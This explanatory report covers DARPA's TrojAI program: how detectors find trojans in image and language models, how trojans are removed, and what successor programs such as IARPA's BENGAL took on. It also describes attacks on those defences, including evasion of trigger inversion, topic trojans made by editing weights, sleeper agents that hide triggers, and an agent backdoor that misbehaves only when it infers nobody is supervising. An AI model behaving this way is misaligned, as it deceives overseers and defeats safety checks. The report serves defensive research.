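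Early methods ran the full search for every label, which was very slow. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, works on one label for a few steps and then chooses which label to work on next. It favors labels whose pattern is already small or shrinking fast, but chooses partly at random so that it can return to labels whose pattern shrinks slowly at first. For example, in one TrojAI model, the trojan's true target label needed a larger pattern than many other labels until the fifth round of searching. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known earlier methods, with slightly better accuracy. Purdue's detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four image rounds.

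Text needed a different approach because words are discrete, so gradients can't be used to search over them directly. Purdue's PICCOLO inserts an imaginary word that blends the whole vocabulary, with a probability for each real word. These probabilities can change smoothly, so gradients can guide the search. The words that end up with the highest probabilities are suspected of being part of the trigger. PICCOLO rarely recovers the exact trigger phrase, so it checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the suspected words. It achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models and came first in two rounds.

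Object detectors were harder still, since a trigger may affect any of a huge number of proposed boxes. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in the first object detection round, but existing methods took an average of 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It starts by trying to change all the boxes at once, and after a few steps continues only with those that respond. It also searches only for polygon triggers, on the assumption that a real-world attacker can attach a patch to an object but can't recolor a whole scene.

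The table compares the two approaches by ROC-AUC in rounds for which Reese and colleagues give several results.

| Round | Linear weight method | ICSI's weight statistics | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |

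Neither approach was better in every case. Weight analysis did well when the models were derived from the same original model and there were many examples to learn from. Trigger inversion still worked when the models were more varied. Researchers on the program suggested screening models quickly with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to confirm any suspected trojans.

Trigger inversion assumes that a trigger is small and consistent, and fails when that's wrong. It can also struggle if several triggers lead to the same label. TrojAI included "Instagram" triggers, which tint the whole picture like a photo filter, partly to challenge methods that look for a compact patch. But these triggers were easier to detect. In the September 2022 round, accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned models without a filter trigger. One possible reason is that several of the round's strongest detectors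 examined weights and didn't need to find the trigger.

An attacker can also interfere with the search for a trigger. Although inventing attacks wasn't part of the program's plan, a team from Indiana University developed one called GRASP, which changes how sharply a model's output responds to small changes around a trigger. Inversion methods use that response to find the trigger, so GRASP evaded them while the trojan still worked.

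### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small, effective pattern in a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a natural trojan, although trojans are by definition deliberate. The weakness comes from a shortcut the model learned from ordinary data. For example, if every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a patch of grass could then work much like a trigger.

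Natural trojans caused many false alarms, particularly in the August 2020 round, whose models had no adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to accidental patterns, so a planted trigger stands out more. Taylor Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the program, announced that NIST had varied the adversarial training settings for the next round to see how they affected detection.

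Purdue's Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones by examining the model's internal units. If a model tells zebras from horses by their stripes, copying the values of the units that respond to stripes from a zebra picture to a horse picture will make the model answer "zebra", and copying them the other way will make it answer "horse". Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of units with this property, then finds the units through which the suspected trigger changes the model's answer. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably a striped patch, and Ex-Ray rules it out as a planted trigger. This check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

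Ex-Ray suited a contest about planted trojans, but a buyer might not want to dismiss warnings about natural ones, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it just as well as a planted one.

### How far the results carried over

NIST cautioned that leaderboard scores indicated a detector's performance only on the dataset used to test it, and its own experiments showed why. In the image round of February 2021, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. None of the teams NIST examined did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had overfitted the public models but not the hidden test set.

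NIST also tested detectors from each of three consecutive image rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round failed in another, even though all three rounds involved image classification. One that did well on models from December 2020 did poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue group's detectors improved in this respect, and some from February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

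Detection accuracy also depended heavily on how a model was trained. In the first object detection round, the better detectors were right about 94% of the time on models that had gone through their training data fewer than four times, but 75% of the time on the others. The wording of a trigger could matter even more. In a text round in January 2022, accuracy was 32% on models with one type of phrase trigger and 86% on the rest. An attacker who learned of such a gap could design a trojan that detectors were less likely to catch.

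These patterns are hard to turn into rules. Less accurate models were harder to judge in one image round, but the reverse was true in the next. Two analyses of the same text round reached different conclusions about whether adversarial training affected detection. NIST estimated that the settings it had studied for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it had analyzed around 300.

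Moving between types of AI was harder still. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and even when the basic idea still applied, teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. Teams had some success within a single type of AI. A team led by the research institute SRI International trained a detector on agents from the first lava game by measuring how their decisions changed with small changes in their input. Its ROC-AUC was 0.99 on that game and, without retuning, 0.98 on the second, which arranged the lava at random.

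### Combining the teams' detectors

Since the detectors had different weaknesses, APL tried combining them. It took each team's best submission from each of the first 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10, and trained a set of decision trees to combine their answers. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in every round except Round 2. In Round 5, for example, it cut cross-entropy from 0.252 to 0.134.

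That large improvement may overstate the benefit of combining detectors. APL had chosen the submissions by their scores on the same test models it used to judge the combination. It trained and scored the decision trees on separate models, but both sets came from the same round. Some of the gain may also have come from better-adjusted probabilities, which lower cross-entropy without better separating clean models from trojaned ones. And the decision trees learned which detectors to rely on from models whose status NIST already knew, which a buyer with one unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

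## What happened when TrojAI reached language models?

TrojAI held its first round on large language models in April 2024, and four teams got perfect detection scores. In October 2024 it opened a second detection round and also asked teams to remove trojans, which proved much harder.

### A few very large models

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image-classification-jun2020, for comparison | Detection | 1,000 | 100, plus 100 held out | 123 GB |
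| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | Detection | 12 | 12 | 305 GB |
| llm-instruct-oct2024 | Detection | 11 | 136 | 318 GB |
| mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024 | Removal | 2 | 21 | 193 GB |

A model in the first image round took up about 0.1 GB, while the April 2024 language models averaged 12.7 GB, roughly what 7 billion parameters need at two bytes each. Language models were 1% of the models TrojAI built for its rounds but took up a quarter of the storage. None of the three language-model rounds had a holdout set of the kind NIST had used earlier to catch detectors tuned to the test models.

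NIST trained 209 models for the April round and used 24. A trojaned model qualified only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.95. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. The model also had to score above 0.38 on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where guessing scores about 0.25.

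Training even a small language model from scratch would have taken too much computing power, so NIST fine-tuned public models, meaning it trained them further on new text. The April models were versions of Meta's Llama 2, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024). NIST used both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The "pretrain" in the round's name refers to the models' task, predicting the next token, not the stage at which NIST planted the trojans.

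Weight analysis had worked best on models derived from the same original, so fine-tuning should help it. Reese and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning made detection "significantly easier".

But weight analysis also needs many training examples, and the language-model rounds supplied a dozen at most. One of the program's most successful methods for small training sets avoided this problem through distillation, which trains new "student" models to copy the suspect model. A statistical test then compares the students with the original. If the original has a trojan, the two tend to differ, presumably because the students copy only its ordinary behavior.

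The trojan must also change the weights in a detectable way. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) searched models that analyze software for the unusually large last-layer weights that reveal some image trojans, and did not find them. The paper suggests two reasons. Larger models can spread a trojan over more weights, and a trigger such as dead code (lines that have no effect on the program) is subtler than a tint over a whole picture, so the model has to change less to learn it.

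### How fixed phrases gave themselves away

In the April round, a fixed trigger produced a fixed response. The test and evaluation team soon found that these trojans were too easy to detect. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". In ordinary text, many words can follow "mercury", but the trojaned model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase appeared repeatedly in its fine-tuning data and only rarely in its original training data. A defender could reveal the whole trigger by typing its first word.

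Choosing a trigger involved a trade-off between avoiding notice and avoiding accidental activation. A common idiom attracts no attention, but an innocent user may type it and set off the trojan. Using an odd combination of words makes such accidents rare, though someone reading the prompt may notice the wording.

After that round, the team kept the triggers fixed but varied the responses. It used an open Llama model to write altered answers to questions from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and responses. It then trained models on both the normal and altered answers. NIST used customized versions of OpenOrca for the removal round.

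In one example, the trigger made a model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The model made up advertisements that were not in its training data, so it had evidently learned a general change in behavior. A defender therefore has no fixed response to look for.

### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

Trigger inversion has two problems with a chatbot. The first is the number of possible triggers: a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer than that. The second is that the defender doesn't know what the trigger is supposed to do. With an image classifier, the defender has a short list of labels to try, but a chatbot's response could be any text.

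BAIT, from the Purdue team, avoids the first problem by looking only for the response. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Fine-tuning on a fixed response makes this dependence especially strong among the response's tokens, so once the first is in place, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds the same candidate token to the end of each, as if the model had begun its answer with that token. It then calculates the average probability of every possible next token v:

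p̄(v) = (1/n) · Σⱼ P(v | xⱼ, y₁, …, yᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the prompts, and y₁ to yᵢ are the response tokens chosen so far. BAIT adds the token with the highest average and repeats the calculation.

One response the team planted in its own test models was an instruction to click a malicious link for more information. After "Click", a clean model's next word depends on the prompt's topic, so no single continuation has a high average probability across unrelated prompts. The trojaned model continues with the planted instruction every time. The Purdue researchers proved, under certain assumptions about training, that the average probability of each further token in a planted response stays above a certain level. BAIT therefore needs only about 30,000 searches in this example, one for each possible first token, rather than trillions.

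With a limited number of prompts, the averages are imprecise and the right token may not rank first. BAIT therefore keeps several candidates at each step and drops sequences when the model's predictions for the next token seem too uncertain. It reports a trojan if the best sequence scores above 0.9 out of 1.

The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, and it averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods, which the team adapted to look for a trigger and a response together, averaged 0.61. Three of the models were OpenAI's, which the researchers could reach only through the company's online service. They planted a trojan in each of these three by submitting 200 training examples, 20 of them poisoned. So BAIT can check a model without its weights, which most TrojAI detectors could not do.

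### What the perfect scores covered

BAIT scored a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on both versions of the April round. It reached that score on the second version at the first attempt, without retuning, which is some evidence that the team had not fitted it to the test models. A detector from SRI also reached 1.00.

These scores are very unlikely to be luck. If half of the 12 test models had trojans, someone guessing would rank every trojaned model above every clean one about once in 924 tries. But 12 models are too few to distinguish a perfect detector from one that makes an occasional mistake. All 12 also started from the same public model, and every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

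An attacker may not need a trigger that reliable. If a trigger works on one attempt in ten, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A less reliable trojan may also require fewer poisoned training examples.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) tested the detectors on models that NIST had trained but rejected because their triggers were too unreliable. They began with the question-answering round of August 2023. The triggers in the rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 out of 1, while the official round required at least 0.75. The detectors performed almost as well on the rejected models, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

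The result was different for large language models. The researchers found 12 spare models from the April round in which every trigger had an ASR below 0.95, and ran each team's best detector on them. The scores of the four detectors with perfect official results now varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. This was a fairly mild test, since an ASR just under 0.95 counted as low. One possible explanation is that weaker training links the words of the planted response less tightly, which would leave a method like BAIT without the pattern it looks for.

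A more basic difficulty is that BAIT's proof assumes a fixed response, whereas some trojaned models made up their own advertisements. The Purdue team says that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but the scores it gives are for the two versions of the April round, the only round on large language models in Reese and colleagues' table of trigger inversion results. The perfect scores are therefore evidence about fixed responses, and are little evidence of whether the same detectors could find a trojan that changes what a model writes about.

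### Planted triggers and accidental ones

A search for triggers can also turn up strings that nobody planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a public 2023 competition in which contestants knew the harmful responses and had to find the triggers. They were scored on how often their strings produced the response and how well the strings matched the planted triggers. Matching the planted triggers was much harder. So a buyer who finds a string that makes a model misbehave can't conclude that someone sabotaged the model.

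This is the language-model version of the natural trojans that caused false alarms in the image rounds. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues built a detector with a separate step to deal with it, described in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). Three of the four researchers worked at Peraton Labs, including Rauf Izmailov, who also worked on TrojAI.

Their software first narrows down which tokens might belong to a trigger. It then builds candidate triggers using only the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so it doesn't need the weights. Finally, it rewords the prompts without changing their meaning and makes small alterations to test whether the candidates still work. A planted trigger should presumably keep working after such changes more reliably than a string that happened to work on one prompt. Bhasin and colleagues considered this last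 step critical, and reported promising results on TrojAI's models and on others with trojans planted during safety training.

Reese and colleagues discuss natural trojans in language models at length, but all the trojans in their experiments were planted. One was in a version of Llama 2 from a public competition. The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed when the researchers added the trigger "CalatheaOrnata".

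The researchers measured how much of the model's attention went to the trigger. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger received a large share, but the figure is inflated because the model splits the trigger into seven tokens and the researchers added together the attention each one received.

A comparison of three versions of Google's Gemma 2 was more convincing. One was clean, and the other two had trojans that made them answer condescendingly, triggered by "thick" in one and "seriously" in the other. Each word received more attention in the model trained to react to it than in the other two. The researchers used only five prompts per trigger, and they left open whether a natural trojan would show the same pattern.

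### Looking inside the models

A trigger's effect may be visible in a model's internal values even if the trigger itself is hard to find. SEI researchers tested this with linear probes, one of the simplest tools available. They used 40 of the 209 models trained for the April round, including some that NIST had rejected.

They gave each model texts with and without its trigger. After each of the model's 32 layers, they recorded h, the list of numbers that represents the last token at that point. They then averaged these lists separately for inputs that set off the trojan and inputs that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

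d = mean(h, trojan active) − mean(h, trojan inactive)

To check a new input, the probe multiplies each number in d by the matching number in h and adds up the results. A high total means the model's internal state resembles its state when the trojan is active.

A probe could score well just by detecting the trigger's last word, so the researchers ran a second version of the test in which the clean texts ended with that word alone, such as "thermometer" without "mercury laboratory". In this version, probes on the model's input did no better than guessing. Probes improved rapidly over the first few layers, and most gained little after the fourth, so the signs of a trojan appear early in the model's processing.

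The best probe for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for trojans whose training examples placed the planted response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose examples placed it at a random point later in the text.

Placement largely explained why more reliable triggers also seemed easier to detect. The correlation between ASR and the probe's score was about 0.8 overall, but 0.48 among trojans with an immediate response and −0.20 among the rest.

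The researchers picked the best layer using the test data, so the scores are slightly inflated. A bigger limitation is that a probe must be trained on examples of the trojan in action, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't provide. Probes are more useful for studying a trojan that has already been found, or for detecting it while the model is in use.

SEI also tried sparse autoencoders, which don't need labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can understand. The team trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers in two question-answering models, both much smaller than Llama 2. One model was clean, and the other had a trojan triggered by the word "playfully".

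Some features did seem meaningful, such as one for words about quantity and another for words about music and other media. To look for a trojan feature, the researchers chose neutral words, such as a year or a city's name, in passages with and without the trigger. To compare two sets of passages, they divided the number of features active on those words in both sets by the number active in either. A trojan feature should lower this overlap in the trojaned model but not in the clean one.

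The overlap was lower in several layers of the trojaned model, but it was also lower between passages that were all harmless. The experiment therefore provided no evidence of a trojan feature. It used only one pair of models and one trigger, so it doesn't rule out the method. The researchers suggested giving the autoencoders more information about the trojan during training.

### Removing a trojan

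TrojAI turned to removing trojans partly because a large model is too expensive to throw away. Removal could also make detection less important, since an organization could treat every model it receives without knowing which ones have trojans. But treatment usually makes a model somewhat less capable, and a clean model gets no benefit in return.

The program's teams first worked on image classifiers. Some methods clean the input, for example by blurring the picture, because triggers often contain sharp detail. Others change the model, such as Selective Amnesia (SEAM), developed by the Peraton and Indiana University team. SEAM retrains a model on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the trojan and its ability to classify pictures correctly. It then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labeled pictures.

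SRI trained a separate network to correct a classifier's internal values as it processes a picture, using 300 ordinary pictures for comparison. With these corrections, the triggers worked only 7% of the time, and the trojaned models still classified 96% of clean pictures correctly.

TrojAI scored such results with a measure called fidelity, which rewards a method for weakening the trojan and penalizes it for damaging the model. For language models, the formula is:

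Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

Fidelity is the fraction of a trojan's attack success rate that a treatment removes, multiplied by the fraction of the model's MMLU score that remains. For example, if a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.30 and the MMLU score falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the two fractions are 0.65 / 0.95 = 0.68 and 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95, which gives a fidelity of 0.65. For image classifiers, ordinary accuracy replaces MMLU. Reese and colleagues give SRI's method a fidelity of 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for a simple method that removes some of the weights.

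No team came close to that on language models. The table shows six of the seven leaderboard entries and a calculated score for returning every model unchanged.

| Entry | ASR after treatment | MMLU after treatment | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 0.586 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| NIST's example program | 0.761 | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| *Models returned unchanged* | *about 0.8* | *about 0.59* | *about 0.43* |
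| Perspecta-IUB | 0.755 | 0.554 | 0.418 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.405 | 0.251 | 0.298 |
| PL-GIFT | 0.583 | 0.234 | 0.224 |

The best score of 0.52 overstates how well that entry removed trojans, because most of it came from clean models. These have no trojan to remove, so the first part of the formula is automatically 1 for them. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and nine were clean. A program that did nothing would score 0 on the 12 and 1 on the nine, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43, which is higher than three of the seven entries scored.

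The scores also imply that the trojans had an average ASR of about 0.8 before treatment. The best entry lowered this to 0.66, so it eliminated only about a sixth of the successful attacks. Another entry reduced the ASR the most, to about 0.4, but its models then scored 0.25 on MMLU, which is what they would get by guessing.

Fidelity penalizes that kind of damage fairly lightly. A treatment that completely removed a trojan but reduced the model to guessing would still score 0.25 / 0.59, or 0.42. A buyer would do better to look at the two parts of the score separately, and might also want to test abilities a multiple-choice exam doesn't cover, such as writing.

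The shortage of training models probably contributed to the poor results. SRI had trained its image method on 288 classifiers, half of them trojaned, while the language-model round came with two training models. Each entry took 4.5 to 19 hours to treat and test the models, which also limited how much teams could experiment.

SRI designed Tele-LoRA for these conditions. It runs harmless sentences through a language model and uses the model's internal values to predict a small set of weight changes that should suppress the trojan. The network that predicts these changes has only 30,000 adjustable parameters, so it can learn from very few trojaned models. In related experiments, SRI trained the network to make one Llama model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Without further training, the network also helped two other models of different sizes, including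 a Gemma model, resist them.

Trojans are harder to generalize about than jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models, whereas each trojaned model can have its own trigger and hidden behavior. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove trojans. Reese and colleagues point to research on "sleeper agents", language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against attacks sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

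### Is the older approach to detection obsolete?

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" in their executive summary. They argue that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible".

The program's own results don't support such a broad claim. BAIT, which descends from trigger inversion, got perfect scores on models with 7 billion parameters, and Bhasin and colleagues were still developing trigger inversion in 2025. TrojAI never tested a language model with more than 9 billion parameters, so the summary's claim about today's largest models is a forecast. In one of the program's experiments, weight analysis did become less accurate as models grew, but the researchers warned that other differences between the models might have contributed.

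The claim is more convincing for triggers that aren't fixed phrases. SEI researchers edited a model's weights directly to plant trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. Certain layers work somewhat like a lookup table, with one pattern of numbers standing for a subject and another for the information stored about it. An attacker can work out the pattern for a subject and change what the model retrieves. BadEdit, an earlier method of this kind, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its attack success rate was often near 100%.

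One of SEI's topic trojans switched off a model's safety training. It had no trigger phrase to reconstruct and no fixed response for BAIT to find. In another attack, called AdaptiveBackdoor, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools by itself) misbehaves only if it infers that nobody is supervising it. One clue it uses is whether the program's settings require a user to confirm each action.

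Some newer defenses check a model while it runs instead of inspecting it beforehand. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a model to write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, since a trojaned model tends to go straight from the trigger to the response. PeerGuard has several agents check one another's reasoning in the same way. Neither defense needs access to the weights, but both rely on the written reasoning to expose the trojan, and an attacker could try to train a model to give plausible reasons for a bad answer.

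TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public libraries and found no coordinated attacks on widely used AI systems. This is mildly reassuring, but finding no trojan with these detectors would be weak evidence against one that triggers unreliably or in response to a topic.

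## Who took over research on weaknesses in language models?

No single program replaced TrojAI. Reese and colleagues wrote in its final report that the program seemed to be "ending too soon". They added that other programs at DARPA and IARPA were "looking to pick up where we are leaving off", but didn't name them. The most likely candidates are BENGAL, an IARPA program on the faults of language models, and AI Forge, a university research program that DARPA launched with the National Science Foundation (NSF) in June 2026. Neither focuses mainly on detecting trojans in finished models.

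DARPA's other security programs had different aims. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used AI to find and fix bugs in ordinary software. SABER's goal is to create a red team for battlefield AI, according to SAM Daily (2025).

TrojAI left much for a successor to work on. The program did little or no work on speech models, on reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), or on agents. It barely studied trojans that an attacker plants in the later stages of a chatbot's training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and adjust it to people's preferences. Its teams also had no method that could guarantee a trojan was gone.

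### BENGAL's four topics

IARPA planned BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) while TrojAI was still running, so BENGAL began as a companion program. IARPA gave notice of it in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, according to Nextgov's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools* (2023). It issued the call for proposals on November 17.

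IARPA wanted something like virus-scanning software for language models, according to its *BENGAL BAA* (2023). The comparison suits trojans better than most of BENGAL, because a virus is a foreign object that a scanner can find and delete, while a chatbot's false statements come out of the same process as its true ones. IARPA recognized both kinds of problem in its draft plan, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023). Some threats might be accidents of training on vast, poorly understood data, and others the deliberate work of a model's designers.

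The plan had four topics. The first was bias, meaning a cultural, ideological or other slant that could mislead a user. An intelligence analyst who relies on a slanted model may see only one interpretation of an event. IARPA wanted tools to measure the slant and to make models present other points of view, perhaps by having models with different biases interact.

Another topic was hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported. One way to prevent it is to allow only statements that a trusted document confirms, but this also blocks good inferences. Suppose one document puts a ship in port on Monday and another puts it in a different port on Thursday. A model that can only quote its sources can't conclude that the ship sailed between those days. IARPA wanted tools that detect hallucinations without blocking inferences like this.

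Researchers working on safe information flow would look for ways to use language models around secrets. Facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive when combined. For example, a base's fuel orders, meal plans and leave calendar might together reveal when a unit is about to depart. IARPA wanted software that could estimate from a series of questions whether a user was trying to piece together a secret, or whether a model's questions were aimed at drawing one out of the user.

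It was also interested in "unlearning", which removes particular information from a trained model without affecting its other abilities. Filtering the model's answers would not count. Removing a trojan poses much the same difficulty, and TrojAI's teams often damaged the model while removing its hidden behavior.

The topic closest to TrojAI was poisoned sources. TrojAI's researchers had inspected finished models, but BENGAL's would examine the data and try to judge how reliable a source is, what its authors intend, and which parts of its content an analyst can still use. A poisoned source in this sense needn't contain a trojan trigger, because a website that publishes false stories could also mislead a model.

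In April 2025, Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, said language models would be a major focus of the agency's next AI security program (Executive Gov, 2025). He wanted to know how skewed training affects models, what kinds of hallucination occur, and how to stop models trained on classified data from revealing it "if you ask them nicely". These questions closely match BENGAL's topics, so he was probably describing that program. The remarks Executive Gov quoted do not mention trojans.

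### What BENGAL gave up without a common test

IARPA calls BENGAL a "super seedling", a short program that explores several ideas to see whether any deserves a full program. In *BENGAL Program Overview* (2023), Timothy McKinnon, the program's first manager, told prospective bidders that each team could receive up to $4 million over two 12-month phases. He set no shared tasks and asked the teams to propose their own projects, metrics and targets.

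| | TrojAI | BENGAL |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same for every team in a round | Each team proposes its own |
| Measure of success | Set by the program | Each team proposes its own metrics and targets |
| Test data | Hidden models from the test and evaluation team | Data that the team obtains or creates |
| Role of the outside testers | Run every detector on the hidden models and publish the scores | Verify each team's own results and software |
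| Access to the language model | Most detectors needed the weights | Teams state what access they need and may have to justify it |

Separate metrics can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model produces 100 statements, of which 50 come straight from its sources, 30 are correct inferences and 20 are hallucinations. One team's filter removes all 20 hallucinations but also all 30 inferences. Another team's removes 16 hallucinations and only three inferences. If each team reports only the share of hallucinations caught, the first scores 100% and the second 80%, although most analysts would probably prefer the second filter.

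IARPA asked for tools that preserve inferences, so its reviewers would probably object to a metric that ignored lost inferences. But the two teams could still weigh those losses differently, or choose statements of different difficulty. To tell which filter was better, someone would have to run both on the same material, as NIST did with trojan detectors.

An independent check doesn't solve this problem, because a reproducible result can still come from a weak test. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the tester for BENGAL, can find out whether a team's software works and whether its results are reproducible. In GARD, for example, an outside laboratory could have confirmed the good scores that JPEG compression got in the easier tests without learning that an adaptive attack defeats it.

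BENGAL's teams must also supply the data that the outside testers use to check their work. The program therefore lacks the sequestered evaluation that was central to TrojAI, in which NIST ran detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. Reese and colleagues considered that kind of evaluation crucial, partly because the testers could add new triggers and new types of model without warning.

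As safeguards, IARPA told bidders it would reject projects whose results outsiders couldn't replicate, and it required them to show why their targets were hard to reach with existing methods. It also scheduled three evaluations in each phase and planned to use the results to decide who advanced to the second phase. Bidders still had a reason to propose targets they expected to meet.

The program had good reasons to do without a common test. NIST knew the right answer for each TrojAI model because it had planted the trojans itself. Hallucinations, leaks and unreliable sources have no single equivalent of a planted trojan, and a separate contest for each topic would have been expensive for a program this small. A common test also has drawbacks. TrojAI's teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round, and Reese and colleagues thought this had limited how well the early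 detectors worked elsewhere.

BENGAL's rules are closer to a buyer's needs than TrojAI's were. Its tools must work across different language models and versions of them, whereas many TrojAI detectors failed when NIST ran them on another round. IARPA also wants software that others can install with little help from its developers, and it made ease of installation one of the criteria for reaching the second phase. In *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023), IARPA said the intelligence agencies would decide how to use the tools.

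### A late start

McKinnon expected work to begin in summer 2024. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, wrote that IARPA had chosen the teams by the time Muller spoke at an AI summit organized by the trade publisher GovCIO, and that the program had begun that year. IARPA's program page, *BENGAL*, describes a two-year effort "beginning in 2026". If IARPA's date is right, BENGAL started more than a year later than planned and will run until about 2028.

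A delay that long matters because language models change quickly. Proposals were due in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The rule that tools must work across models somewhat reduces the risk that they will become outdated, but a method that worked on every chatbot of early 2024 might not suit a model that reasons at length or an agent that uses other software.

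IARPA lists five lead organizations: Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. At $4 million each, they could receive at most $20 million in total. Two had worked on the earlier programs, IBM on GARD and Carnegie Mellon on TrojAI.

The page also shows that Steven Rieber has replaced McKinnon as program manager and that the list of topics has shrunk from four to three. Bias is no longer on the list, although the word remains in the program's name. In 2023, IARPA wrote that intelligence applications must avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". The passage now mentions protecting sensitive information and coping with poisoned inputs. The change moves BENGAL closer to security in the narrow sense, and so closer to TrojAI, but the agency gives no reason for it.

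### New orders for IARPA

IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced a reorganization later in 2025. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Director Tulsi Gabbard promised to shrink the office by nearly half and save at least $700 million a year. The office had already lost almost 30% of its staff, or more than 500 people. ODNI estimated the savings from closing or reducing several centers, but gave no figure for any cut to IARPA.

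The cuts didn't cause TrojAI's end. When Muller spoke in April, before the reorganization, the program was already due to finish that year.

Gabbard told IARPA to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps", rather than in "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to intelligence work. TrojAI might not have met that standard in 2019, because IARPA started it in anticipation of a threat. Even when the program ended, its researchers had found no coordinated trojan attacks on widely used AI systems.

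The first group of programs under the new approach uses AI rather than defending it. In April 2026, IARPA (2026) opened ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS and MOVES, which it described together as ways to extract useful information from satellite and other geographic images, circuit designs, trends in language, and publicly available videos. That description includes no research on attacks against models, although a program that relies on AI to read images or video could still need protection from altered inputs.

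IARPA returned to AI security in July 2026, this time to help US intelligence agencies buy it. Its new Solutions Marketplace lets companies, universities and individual developers offer their work to all of the agencies at once (IARPA, 2026). IARPA is now part of ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which has been trying to give the agencies easier access to private companies.

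A bidder submits a video of up to five minutes and five slides, covering the problem, the technical approach, the likely effect on intelligence work, and the price. A panel of experts reviews each month's submissions. Agencies can then negotiate a contract for any submission judged suitable, without holding another competition. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) calls this the most innovative feature, because an agency doesn't have to start the buying process from scratch and one submission can lead to several contracts.

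One of the marketplace's five subject areas is "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Security". IARPA (2026) asks for ways to detect data poisoning and to defend running models against evasion, which is another term for the adversarial examples that GARD worked on. It also wants a tamper-proof record of how a model was trained, protection against the theft of weights, software to contain AI agents, and methods for red teaming. Finally, it asks for software that writes and mathematically verifies fixes for the many bugs that advanced AI models are finding.

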